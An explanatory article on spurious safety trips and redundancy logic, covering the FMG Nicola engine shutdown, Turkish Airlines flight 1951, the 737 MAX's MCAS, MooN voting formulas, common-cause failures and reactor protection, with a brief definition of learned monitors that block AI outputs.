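# Unwarranted Safety Trips: Single Faulty Sensors, Redundancy Logic and Learned Monitors

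## What is a spurious trip?

Ships' engines, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have automatic safety systems that stop or override the equipment when a measurement, such as oil pressure or reactor temperature, crosses a limit. This automatic action is called a trip. A spurious trip occurs when there is no dangerous condition, often because one instrument has failed while the others give normal readings. The opposite failure is when the safety system does nothing about a real danger, and a design that guards against one of these failures often makes the other more likely. Classifiers trained on data now also trigger safety actions, such as braking cars and blocking the output of language models, and they too can act when there is no danger.

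### The shutdown of the FMG Nicola

On 7 February 2025 the 327-metre bulk carrier FMG Nicola left Port Hedland, in Western Australia, with about 237,000 tonnes of iron ore. Its main engine shut down at 1515, while the ship was following a dredged channel that narrows in places to 162 metres. Two harbour pilots were aboard and three tugs were in attendance. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *Loss of propulsion of FMG Nicola* (2026), found that the emergency shutdown switch for low lubricating oil pressure had activated in error and that everything else on the engine was normal.

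The ATSB had already described the oil system in an interim report under the same title, *Loss of propulsion of FMG Nicola* (2025). Lubricating oil keeps the metal surfaces in the engine's bearings apart, and an engine that loses it can wreck itself. The designers therefore arranged a series of responses to falling pressure, here in kilopascals (the atmosphere exerts about 100 kPa):

| Oil pressure | Response |
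|---|---|
| About 250 kPa | None: normal running |
| 210 kPa | Standby oil pump starts |
| 200 kPa | Low-pressure alarm sounds |
| 180 kPa | Engine slows down automatically |
| 160 kPa | A separate switch shuts the engine down |

The ship's monitoring system compared the measured pressure with those limits and controlled the pump, the low-pressure alarm and the slow-down. The shutdown switch was independent of that circuit. In a real loss of oil, the crew would expect the pump, the alarm and the slow-down to come in turn before the engine stopped. On the Nicola, the engine stopped without any of these happening first, and the pressure display showed no fluctuation.

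When engineers later tested the switch, it acted erratically and at 185 kPa instead of 160. The 25 kPa shift alone does not explain the shutdown, because oil at the normal 250 kPa was still 65 kPa above the pressure at which the switch acted on test. The erratic behaviour probably matters more, and The Maritime Executive, in *ATSB Finding of a Faulty Switch Causing Engine Shutdown Changes Operations* (2026), reported that the investigators blamed an intermittent malfunction. In a genuine slow leak, however, the shift would have stopped the engine before the automatic slow-down began at 180 kPa.

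The monitoring system could wait for a set period before acting on a signal, but for the oil shutdown that period was only 0.1 seconds, so even a flicker of the switch could stop the engine. The manufacturer later advised that the delay could be as long as 2 seconds, and the crew reset it to 1.9. The longer delay slightly increases the risk in a real emergency, since the bearings run for almost two seconds longer without enough oil. It also helps only against short false signals, because a switch stuck in the tripped position would still stop the engine after 1.9 seconds.

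The ship was without propulsion for eight minutes. The engineers identified which trip had acted, confirmed that the engine's systems were working normally and reset the lockout, which prevents a restart until someone clears it by hand. Resetting it meant returning the engine telegraph, which orders engine speed, to "stop" on the bridge and in the machinery control room, then pressing a button. They restarted the engine at 1523, dead slow. Two minutes later the ship's speed had fallen from 8.3 knots to 4.3, and the ship continued along the side of the channel until extra tugs helped bring it clear.

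Accounts differ on how close the ship came to grounding. The Maritime Executive described it as "within inches of grounding", while the ATSB's news release, *Erroneous switch activation led to bulk carrier engine shutdown in Port Hedland* (2026), reported only an increased risk of grounding. The investigators found no evidence that the hull had touched the seabed. The risk was still serious. The Nicola drew almost 17.7 metres at the stern, in a channel that the port maintains at about 15 metres, and needed the tide to make up the difference. A disabled ship there can strand as the water falls, and as many as three other large ships may already be committed to the same channel.

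The crew fitted a new switch and set it to 160 kPa. The ship's managers now require monthly calibration of the oil pressure switches, and they halved the life of the shutdown switch from five years to two and a half. The operator, FMG International, applied the shorter interval to its whole fleet, according to Baird Maritime's *Erroneous switch caused sudden propulsion loss on bulk carrier, ATSB report says*, and wrote a procedure for responding quickly to this kind of shutdown. The port authority revised its emergency and towage procedures. These changes should make false shutdowns rarer or shorter, though more frequent calibration does little to protect against an intermittent fault. The crew had last checked the engine's pressure sensors less than three months before the incident. None of the changes in the ATSB's summary added a second switch that would also have to trip before the engine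 stops.

### Channels and setpoints

A sensor is a device that responds to a physical quantity. The Nicola's engine had two kinds monitoring the pressure of the same oil. A pressure transducer turned the pressure into a continuously varying signal, while pressure switches were either on or off. A sensor cannot stop an engine without wiring and logic, so engineers usually reason about the whole chain, which they call a channel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a channel in US nuclear practice as starting at the process itself, including the sensor, and ending with the device that holds the setpoint. A fault anywhere in the channel, such as a loose wire or a bad sensor, can produce a false call for a trip.

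The trip setpoint is the value at which a reading calls for a trip, 160 kPa for the Nicola. Where a plant has a safety limit, a value that some quantity must never pass, US nuclear regulations require the operator to choose a setpoint at which automatic action will correct the situation before the quantity reaches the limit. The setpoint is therefore some way short of the limit, by a margin that depends on how wrong the instrument might be. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which the allowance for each random error must cover that error with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level.

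The allowance is open to argument because drift, an instrument's slow shift between calibrations, can be added up in different ways. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25% of its span every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift always goes the same way, the four periods add up to 1%. If each period's drift is random and independent of the others, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 0.5%. On an instrument with a span of 400 kPa, these totals are 4 kPa and 2 kPa, compared with an error of 25 kPa in the Nicola's switch.

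A generous allowance moves the setpoint away from the danger and closer to normal operating conditions, so a smaller error or an ordinary dip in pressure is enough to cause an unnecessary trip.

### Safe states and fail-safe design

A trip puts the equipment into a safe state, which the designers assume to be free of the hazard. For an engine short of oil, the safe state is standstill. In a fail-safe design, a fault in the safety system also puts the equipment into that state. A common method is to keep a current flowing through the trip circuit during normal running and to trip when the current stops, so that a cut wire or a dead power supply has the same effect as a real alarm. Most safety systems in the process industries work on this principle, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) notes that this makes them prone to act when nothing is wrong.

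Classification systems differ on whether a spurious trip counts as a fault. Mary Ann Lundteigen and Marvin Rausand, reliability engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compare several in their teaching material. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious activation as a "safe failure" because it leaves the equipment in the safe state. OREDA, the oil industry's reliability database, classes the same event as critical because it stops production. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand add other drawbacks: the stress of stopping and restarting, the hazards of start-up, and operators' loss of confidence in a system that repeatedly trips without cause. They also note that some spurious activations are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag inflating while the car is being driven.

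The Nicola case is similar to the airbag case. A stopped engine was the safe state for the bearings, and the switch failed in the direction that the standard calls safe, but stopping was hazardous for a laden ship in a narrow tidal channel. A state is safe only for a particular thing and against a particular danger, and the designer of an engine shutdown is thinking about the engine.

### Spurious trips and missed demands

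In safety engineering, a "demand" is a dangerous condition that requires the safety system to act. A safety system can go wrong by acting without a demand, which is a spurious trip, or by failing to act on one, which is a missed demand. For example, if the Nicola's oil had really drained away and the shutdown switch had not moved, the missed demand would have left the engine running until its bearings failed.

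Lundteigen and Rausand drew a finer distinction in an earlier paper, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008). A spurious operation occurs when a single element, such as one sensor, activates without a demand. A spurious trip occurs when the whole system then carries out its safety function, and a spurious shutdown when the process stops, in part or entirely. The distinction is useful because a designer can put a check between these events, so that one bad sensor does not stop the plant. On the Nicola, the only check was the tenth of a second, after which the system responded to the faulty switch by ordering a shutdown and the engine stopped.

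Broken parts are one of several causes of spurious trips. A system may also be designed to go to the safe state when it detects that its own channels are defective, because it can no longer be relied on for protection. False demands can cause trips even when every component works. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight, and one that responds to the flame of a welder's torch, which is a real flame but no emergency. Calibrating or replacing the detector would not prevent the sunlight trip, because the detector is working properly and responding to an input that its designers did not want it to act on.

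The standard defence against a broken part is redundancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as the provision of alternative equipment, identical or different in design, so that any one item can perform the required function whatever the state of the other. By that definition, the Nicola's shutdown had no redundancy, despite the other instruments on its oil line. The transducer's signal could raise an alarm, but the shutdown at 160 kPa depended on one switch. The definition mainly addresses missed demands, not spurious trips. A second switch that could stop the engine on its own would protect against a missed demand but add another source of spurious trips, which is why designers often make channels vote.

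Nuclear regulators and standards organisations also define redundancy more often than spurious activation. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, compared the terms used by 17 of them and found that 13 defined redundancy. It found only one entry related to spurious activation, from South Korea's regulator, which concerned computer security.

### Three meanings of "out of range"

After a spurious trip, people often say that a sensor was "out of range". The phrase covers three situations that call for different responses.

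Some sensor readings are physically impossible. A perfect vacuum is about 101 kPa below atmospheric pressure, so a gauge that reads 150 kPa below atmospheric has failed, whatever the state of the oil.

Other values may be true but lie outside what the instrument can measure. Suppose that a transducer covers 0 to 400 kPa and a blocked pipe drives the pressure to 500 kPa. Depending on the design, the output stops at 400 or moves into a band beyond the scale, reserved for out-of-range readings. A setpoint can also end up outside the range. In a standard for nuclear instruments, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000) described setpoints so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift had carried them past it, "nullifying the trip function". The reading could then never reach the setpoint, so a real demand would not have caused a trip.

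A reading of 150 kPa on the Nicola would be neither of these, because oil can be at that pressure and an ordinary transducer can measure it. The value is beyond the trip setpoint, and if it is true, the system should trip, as its designers intended.

A simple range check rejects any reading outside the validity range, which runs from the lowest to the highest acceptable value. It catches the gauge with the impossible vacuum. It also catches the pressure of 500 kPa if the transducer's output leaves the scale, but an output that stops at 400 kPa passes unless the engineer has set the upper limit slightly lower. Even when the check catches this reading, it shows only that the reading is unusable, and the pressure in the pipe is still dangerous. A false reading of 150 kPa always passes because it looks the same as a true one. Narrowing the validity range to exclude it would also make the system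 reject the true readings that should trip it.

A range check could not have caught the fault on the Nicola, because the shutdown switch did not report a pressure value, only one of two valid states. Other evidence suggested that the switch was wrong. The pressure display had not moved, and the pump, alarm and slow-down had not activated. The engineers pieced this together themselves after the engine had stopped.

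### Learned monitors

A learned monitor is a classifier, trained on examples, that scores each input and triggers a safety action, such as a warning or a block, when the score passes a threshold. The threshold serves as a trip setpoint, and developers choose it by measuring on sample data how often the monitor acts without cause and how often it misses a real case. Those error rates apply to the kinds of input in the sample, which make up the monitor's calibrated regime. They do not directly measure performance on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used to train and calibrate the monitor.

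## Why would a safety system act on one sensor when others disagree?

Engineers have had good reasons to build safety systems that act on one false reading even when a correct one is available a few metres away, although such systems look badly designed. The reasons are easiest to see in a plant where an unnecessary stop loses only a few hours' production.

### The case for a single sensor

The strongest reason to let one sensor trigger a shutdown is that it can work independently of the plant's ordinary monitoring system, which may itself be faulty in an emergency. If a pressure transducer sticks at a normal reading, the alarms that depend on it don't sound, and a shutdown that used the same transducer would fail too. A separate switch, like the one on the FMG Nicola, would still stop the engine. If the transducer had to confirm the switch's signal, a stuck transducer could block a necessary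 shutdown.

Each added part can also block a real trip. If a sensor fails to respond in 1% of emergencies, a system that relies on it alone misses 1% of them. If two such sensors must agree before the system acts, and they fail independently, the system misses almost 2% (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199), not counting faults in the logic that compares them.

Both arguments assume that an unnecessary trip does little harm. If a missed demand would destroy the plant and a spurious trip would lose a day's output, the designer should accept many spurious trips to avoid one missed demand. This reasoning fails where the trip is itself dangerous, as on the Nicola.

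Aircraft makers must put this judgement in writing, in a functional hazard assessment. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes the procedure. Engineers consider what would happen if a function stopped working or acted wrongly, and they assign the result to a severity class. A "catastrophic" failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and its probability must be no more than one in a billion. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload, and its probability limit is looser. If engineers underrate the severity of a false activation, a design that depends on one sensor can pass without closer examination.

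Certifiers also rely on pilots to correct some faults. US rules require that a fault in one system not disturb another, but according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), no aircraft system would pass if this were applied rigidly. Certifiers accept such a fault if the crew gets a timely and unambiguous warning and can then correct the problem.

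### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The Dutch Safety Board was investigating the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul. The aircraft came down about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots.

The Turkish airliner that crashed in 2009 had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground. The right one was accurate and supplied the autopilot in use. The left one supplied the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control engine power. Reuters' *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board* (2009) reported the investigators' early finding that the left altimeter showed −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 1,950 feet.

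The autothrottle could also use the right altimeter, but only if the left one reported a fault. Each altimeter's computer labeled every height it sent as "normal" if the value was usable, "fail warn" if the computer had detected a fault in the altimeter, or "non computed data" if the returning signal was too weak to process. A "fail warn" label from the left altimeter would also have put a red flag on the captain's display.

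The reading of −8 feet raised no flag. It was impossible for an aircraft in flight, but it was within the altimeter's design range, so the value alone did not count as invalid. The computer's self-test also found no fault, even after the crash. The manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed directly from the transmitting side to the receiving side without reaching the ground. The computer would then have timed a very short journey and calculated a very low height, even though its own circuits were working correctly. The investigators could not establish a single cause.

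The flight recorder did not store the validity labels, so the investigators inferred them from tests on the same type of autothrottle. The test unit reduced thrust, as the one on the flight had, when they supplied false heights labelled "normal", but it did not respond when they labelled the same heights "non computed data". At least some of the false heights on the flight must therefore have carried the "normal" label.

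The false height let the autothrottle enter a mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles just before touchdown. The autothrottle enters this mode when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. At 2,000 feet the autopilot was still holding altitude. When the crew selected a fixed rate of descent instead, they unknowingly met the last condition, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

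An autothrottle is a control function that works continuously to hold a speed, not a safety system that acts only when it detects danger. Retard flare still worked like a trip. When a reading crossed a threshold, the mode automatically reduced the engines to idle, which was safe in the expected situation. Idle thrust is appropriate 27 feet above a runway but dangerous if it persists at 1,000 feet. There is also less reason to trust one sensor here than in an emergency shutdown, because a pilot can close the throttles by hand if the mode fails to engage.

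The loss of speed was hard to notice at first. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft to join its final approach close to the runway and above the glide path, the ideal line of descent. It had to slow down and descend at the same time, so the crew expected the engines to be at idle. In a study commissioned by the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) found that the automation behaved as they expected for 70 seconds. After that the speed should have stabilised, but the autothrottle kept the engines at idle while the autopilot, using the correct height, raised the nose to stay on the glide path.

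| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 feet | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 feet | 158 knots | Crew selects landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 feet | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 feet | 107 knots | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |

In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift to keep the aircraft flying. The first officer responded to the warning by pushing the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls. The autothrottle, still in retard flare, pulled the levers back to idle. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, after the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet. Boeing's flight tests showed that recovery from a stall would take at least 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

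The Dutch Safety Board criticised the crew for not monitoring the speed and for continuing below 1,000 feet before they had finished preparing to land. Dekker put more weight on what the pilots could have known. They had noticed a problem with the left altimeter, but they could not have learned from any manual or training course that the autothrottle always used it. With the right autopilot engaged, they could reasonably have believed that the fault no longer mattered. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully, which left what Dekker called a "single-failure pathway" in place.

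Other crews caught the same fault. In four incidents later in 2009, pilots took control of the thrust levers within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than four knots below the selected value. But those aircraft were already on the glide path in stable approaches, where a sudden change to idle stands out. The crew near Amsterdam had to notice that a normal-looking reduction in thrust had gone on too long.

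Boeing's safety review board had considered this failure five years earlier, in 2004, when it discussed two flights on which negative heights had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, because the fault was unlikely to occur below 500 feet and the pilots would have enough warning to recover. Reports from airlines also made the altimeter faults look rarer than they were. Recordings from the aircraft that crashed showed 148 instances of false heights in 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few.

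Having two altimeters may have added to the confidence. Turkish Airlines' maintenance company believed that each was a backup for the other, and Boeing told the Board that if one system failed in flight, the other would take over. For the autothrottle, this was true only if the left altimeter detected its own failure.

From 2006, new 737s with a different make of autothrottle had software that compared the two altimeters and prevented retard flare if they differed by more than 20 feet. The software was incompatible with about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and no aviation authority made it mandatory. Even with this software, the Board's tests with both autopilots engaged showed that a landing command from a flight control computer could still activate retard flare when the altimeters disagreed. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry in an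 online aviation safety reference, attributes the lack of an effective changeover to "grandfather rights", under which US regulators let Boeing keep old designs in an updated aircraft.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up and to make the control column harder to pull as the angle of attack increased. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and too large an angle causes a stall. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when this angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

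The aircraft had two flight control computers and two vanes that measured this angle, one on each side. Each computer received the angle from the vane on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. MCAS therefore relied on one vane per flight, no matter how much the other vane's reading differed.

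Pulling back on a 737's control column normally stops the stabiliser from moving in the nose-down direction. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active. The change made MCAS more dependable when the angle of attack really was high, but it also meant that pilots could not stop a false activation by pulling back on the column.

Pilots could still stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, the system lowered the nose again. Boeing assumed pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. Lowering the nose should reduce a genuinely high angle and end the cycle, but a faulty vane could keep reading high whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

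On 28 October 2018 engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. KNKT found that the replacement was off by 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning shook the control column throughout and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. They reported some of the faults, but not the stall warning or their use of the cutout switches.

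The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people aboard. At one point the left vane gave an angle of 18 degrees and the right one −3 degrees. During one period of just over four minutes, MCAS activated 17 times and the pilots countered it with nose-up trim. Meanwhile the first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the false angle had also corrupted the speed and altitude on the captain's display. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

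Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after starting its take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB, describes both vanes as reading normally during the take-off run. Just after lift-off, the left vane's reading rose to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right vane's reached no more than 15.3. The difference was 59 degrees at first and about 49 near the end of the recording. The flight recorder captured four automatic nose-down commands, though the third did not move the stabiliser. After the fourth, the nose kept dropping even though the force on the control columns reached an estimated 110 pounds.

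Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian vane failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that it had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report omitted the evidence. The cause matters for preventing vane faults but matters less for judging MCAS, because the Lion Air vane had a calibration error and the result was the same.

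### How Boeing rated a false activation

Boeing assessed the hazard in a flight simulator in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. It rated both an unwanted movement to that limit and one lasting three seconds as "major" in normal flight.

The rating depended on assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models and considered consistent with US guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow any memorised emergency procedures that applied. AirlineRatings, an aviation website, reported that the guidance gave pilots three seconds to respond and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

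The simulator tests were easier than the real emergency. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false reading from a vane. The pilots in the simulator had to deal with a moving trim wheel, a heavier control column and a falling nose. The pilots of flight 610 also had a continuous stall warning and messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed.

In March 2016 Boeing increased the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, more than four times the original figure, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The hazard rating did not change. In its simulator evaluation, Boeing rated the larger movement at low speed as only "minor". The worst case was still at high speed, where the limit, now 0.65 degrees, had barely changed. Boeing did not repeat the three-second test with pilots, because the stabiliser would not reach the new limit in that time.

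This reasoning is sound for a single movement that a pilot corrects promptly. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and use the procedure for it. On flight 610, the movement stopped whenever the pilots used the trim switches and later began again, so it fit neither case. KNKT concluded that the repeated activations and the pilots' actual responses were inconsistent with a "major" rating. According to AirInsight, an aviation analysis site that quoted the Indonesian findings, the rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

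The assumptions about pilots had some basis, because the crew from Denpasar stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. But they were the only one of three crews to land safely. Before the Lion Air crash, neither the flight manual nor pilot training had covered MCAS. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had told all operators about it four months before the Ethiopian crash, so telling pilots about the system was not enough to prevent a second accident.

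### Where the second signal was

The simplest reason a safety system acts on one signal is that it has no second one. The FMG Nicola, for example, had no second shutdown switch.

On the 737 MAX, each vane supplied a different computer, so the computer running MCAS received only one vane's signal. Other systems on the aircraft compared the two sides and warned the Lion Air pilots that their airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, while MCAS continued to act on the left vane. Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to alert pilots when the vanes disagreed, but the software enabled this alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety. A working alert would have given the pilots better information but would not have stopped MCAS.

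On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the autothrottle was connected to a second altimeter, on the right-hand side, but did not compare the two signals. A comparison would have revealed a difference of almost 2,000 feet. A software change alone can sometimes correct this kind of design, whereas a missing sensor or connection may require new equipment. In every case, though, adding a comparison means that a fault in the second sensor can prevent a necessary action.

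## How does voting prevent spurious trips, and what does it cost?

A second sensor can protect against missed demands if either sensor can trip the system alone, or against spurious trips if the two must agree, but not against both. A third sensor lets the system tolerate one fault of either kind, because the two working sensors can outvote the faulty one.

### Counting votes

Engineers describe these arrangements as MooN ("M out of N"), meaning that the system trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. The single shutdown switch on the FMG Nicola was therefore a 1oo1 system. In the table, a "dead" channel is one that would not signal a trip in an emergency.

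| Voting | If one channel trips falsely | If one channel is dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | Spurious trip | Missed demand |
| 1oo2 | Spurious trip | The other channel can still trip the system |
| 2oo2 | No trip, but the other channel can now cause one alone | Missed demand |
| 2oo3 | No trip, but either of the other two can now cause one alone | The other two can still trip the system if they agree |
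| 2oo4 | No trip, but any of the other three can now cause one alone | Any two of the other three can still trip the system |

Lundteigen and Rausand show that a MooN system can tolerate M − 1 channels that trip falsely and N − M dead channels. A 2oo4 system therefore still works with two dead channels, but two false trips stop the plant, as in 2oo3.

1oo2 and 2oo2 can differ only in their wiring. A fail-safe circuit trips when its current stops. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, puts two switches in series for 1oo2, so that opening either one interrupts the current. For 2oo2 it puts the switches in parallel, so that the current flows until both open. A 2oo3 circuit has three parallel pairs, one for each possible pair of channels, connected in series. Each switch then needs two contacts, which adds cost and complexity. Kenexis advises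 using a single device wherever it is reliable enough.

### How often each arrangement fails

Suppose each channel trips falsely at an average rate L and takes time R to repair. A 1oo1 system then trips spuriously at rate L, and a 1oo2 system at rate 2L because either channel can trip it.

A 2oo2 system trips spuriously only when false trips on both channels overlap. Either channel can trip first, at a combined rate of 2L. The other must then trip falsely before technicians repair the first, which has a probability of about LR, so the spurious trip rate is about 2L²R. In a 2oo3 system, any of three channels can trip first and either of the other two can follow, which gives 3L × 2LR, or 6L²R. For 2oo4, the rate is 4L × 3LR, or 12L²R. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) derives the general formula for MooN systems and points out that an ISA technical report had the 2oo4 formula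 wrong.

Missed demands depend instead on the rate D at which channels die and the interval T between tests, because a dead channel usually gives no sign of its failure until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. The probability that a channel is dead rises from zero just after a test to about DT just before the next, so it averages DT/2. A 2oo2 system misses a demand if either channel is dead, which doubles the average to DT. A 1oo2 system misses one only if both are dead. The probability of that grows with the square of the time since the test and averages (DT)²/3. A 2oo3 system misses a demand if both channels in any of its three pairs are dead, which gives (DT)², and a 2oo4 system does so if all the channels in any of its four groups of three are dead, which gives (DT)³.

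The example in the next table uses Kenexis' value for L, 4.5 false trips per million hours, or one per channel about every 25 years. It uses a repair time of 72 hours and a DT of 0.066, which follows from Kenexis' probabilities.

| Voting | Spurious trip rate | Example, per million hours | Probability of missing a demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | L | 4.5 | DT/2 | 3.3% |
| 1oo2 | 2L | 9.0 | (DT)²/3 | 0.14% |
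| 2oo2 | 2L²R | 0.003 | DT | 6.6% |
| 2oo3 | 6L²R | 0.009 | (DT)² | 0.43% |
| 2oo4 | 12L²R | 0.017 | (DT)³ | 0.03% |

Compared with a single channel, 2oo3 reduces spurious trips by a factor of about 500 and missed demands by a factor of almost eight. It needs two more channels, and it still misses three times as many demands as 1oo2. A 2oo2 system has the fewest spurious trips but misses twice as many demands as a single sensor, so Kenexis would use it only where the safety requirement is low.

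At 0.009 per million hours, the 2oo3 system would trip falsely about once in 13,000 years. Real systems are likely to do worse, because these formulas assume that channels fail independently.

### Common-cause failures

A technician who calibrates three sensors against the same faulty gauge can make all three wrong at once, and voting does not protect against that. Reliability engineers usually account for these common-cause failures by assuming that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures, called β (beta), affects all the channels together.

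If β is 5%, the three channels trip together at 5% of L, or 0.225 times per million hours, about 25 times the rate from independent failures. The independent rate falls slightly, from 0.009 to 0.008, because only 95% of failures are now independent. The total is 0.233 per million hours, or one spurious trip in about 490 years.

Voting can therefore reduce spurious trips by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 in this example, however many channels have to agree. The rates for 2oo2, 2oo3 and 2oo4 also become nearly equal, at between 0.22 and 0.25 spurious trips per million hours. This makes 2oo3 look much better than 2oo2, since it causes hardly any more spurious trips and misses far fewer demands. If 5% of the dangerous failures are also shared, 2oo3 misses about 0.55% of demands, compared with 6.6% for 2oo2.

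The real fraction may be higher than 5%. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among process transmitters, which measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, 32 of the 112 hidden dangerous failures were part of common-cause events. They suggested a β of 15% for this equipment, up from the 6% assumed in an industry handbook. They also suggested raising β from 5% to 12% for shutdown valves and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. Installations varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so an average may be a poor estimate for a particular plant. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, have since updated the handbook's factors.

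A β of 15% would raise the spurious trip rate in the example to about 0.68 per million hours, or one trip in about 170 years. This is only an illustration, because the Norwegian data cover dead channels, not false trips, and Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the two can have different shared causes. For instance, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

The simple model also assumes that a shared cause affects every channel or none. The PDS method, developed for Norway's oil industry, allows for causes that affect only some channels. It multiplies β by 2.0 for 2oo3 and by 2.8 for 2oo4, because there are more ways for two channels to fail together in a larger group. In the example, this would raise the common-cause rate for 2oo3 from 0.225 to 0.45.

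The formulas also simplify by treating the channels as identical and their failure rates as constant, and by assuming that someone notices a falsely tripped channel at once. Neglecting a channel's warning light can therefore undo much of the benefit of voting. If nobody noticed the trip until an annual test, the channel would stay tripped for an average of six months, and the independent part of the 2oo3 rate would rise from 0.009 to about 0.53 per million hours, more than the common-cause part at 5%.

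A full calculation would also include spurious trips that start in the logic unit or the valves, and those caused by false demands. For example, sunlight may set off three fire detectors on the same wall, in which case voting would not prevent the trip.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to consider spurious trips but leaves the method to them. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required a safety system's specification to include a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate". The second edition, from 2016, requires such a figure for every safety function and is still current, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). Ye notes that the standard gives no formula for the rate and that safety engineers often overlook it because they concentrate on missed demands. Spurious trips can also lead to missed demands, because operators who stop trusting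 a system may bypass it.

### Bypassed and faulty channels

A voting system has to keep protecting the plant while technicians test or repair one of its channels. The first edition of IEC 61511 allowed a plant to keep running during the repair of a detected dangerous fault if its safety system could tolerate one fault. If the repair took longer than the reliability calculation assumed, a specified action had to put or keep the plant in a safe state. The standard also required an alarm or a procedure to alert operators to any bypass.

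The designer of a 2oo3 system decides how to count a missing channel. Counting it as a vote to trip leaves a 1oo2 system, in which either remaining channel can stop the plant. Bypassing it leaves a 2oo2 system, in which both must agree. In the example without common causes, the 1oo2 system has 9 spurious trips per million hours and misses 0.14% of demands, while the 2oo2 system has 0.003 spurious trips per million hours and misses 6.6% of demands.

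Counting the channel as tripped during a short repair adds little risk of a spurious trip. The probability that one of the other two channels trips falsely within 72 hours is about 1 in 1,500. If the repair has to wait a year, the probability rises to about 8%.

The rule can also change as more sensors drop out. *Power supply with nuclear reactor*, a US patent, describes logic that normally needs two of four sensors to trip a reactor. When only two sensors are left, either one is enough, and when only one is left, the reactor trips automatically. This favours protection over availability and assumes that shutting down is safe.

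### Reactor protection

The NRC training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) explains why one family of US reactors has four channels. A 1oo2 system would trip whenever one channel failed in the tripped direction, and testing one channel would leave only a single sensor. A 2oo3 system can tolerate one channel that trips falsely or fails to trip, but the manual assumes that technicians test a channel by putting it in the tripped state, which leaves the other two as 1oo2. With four channels, technicians can bypass one for testing and still have 2oo3.

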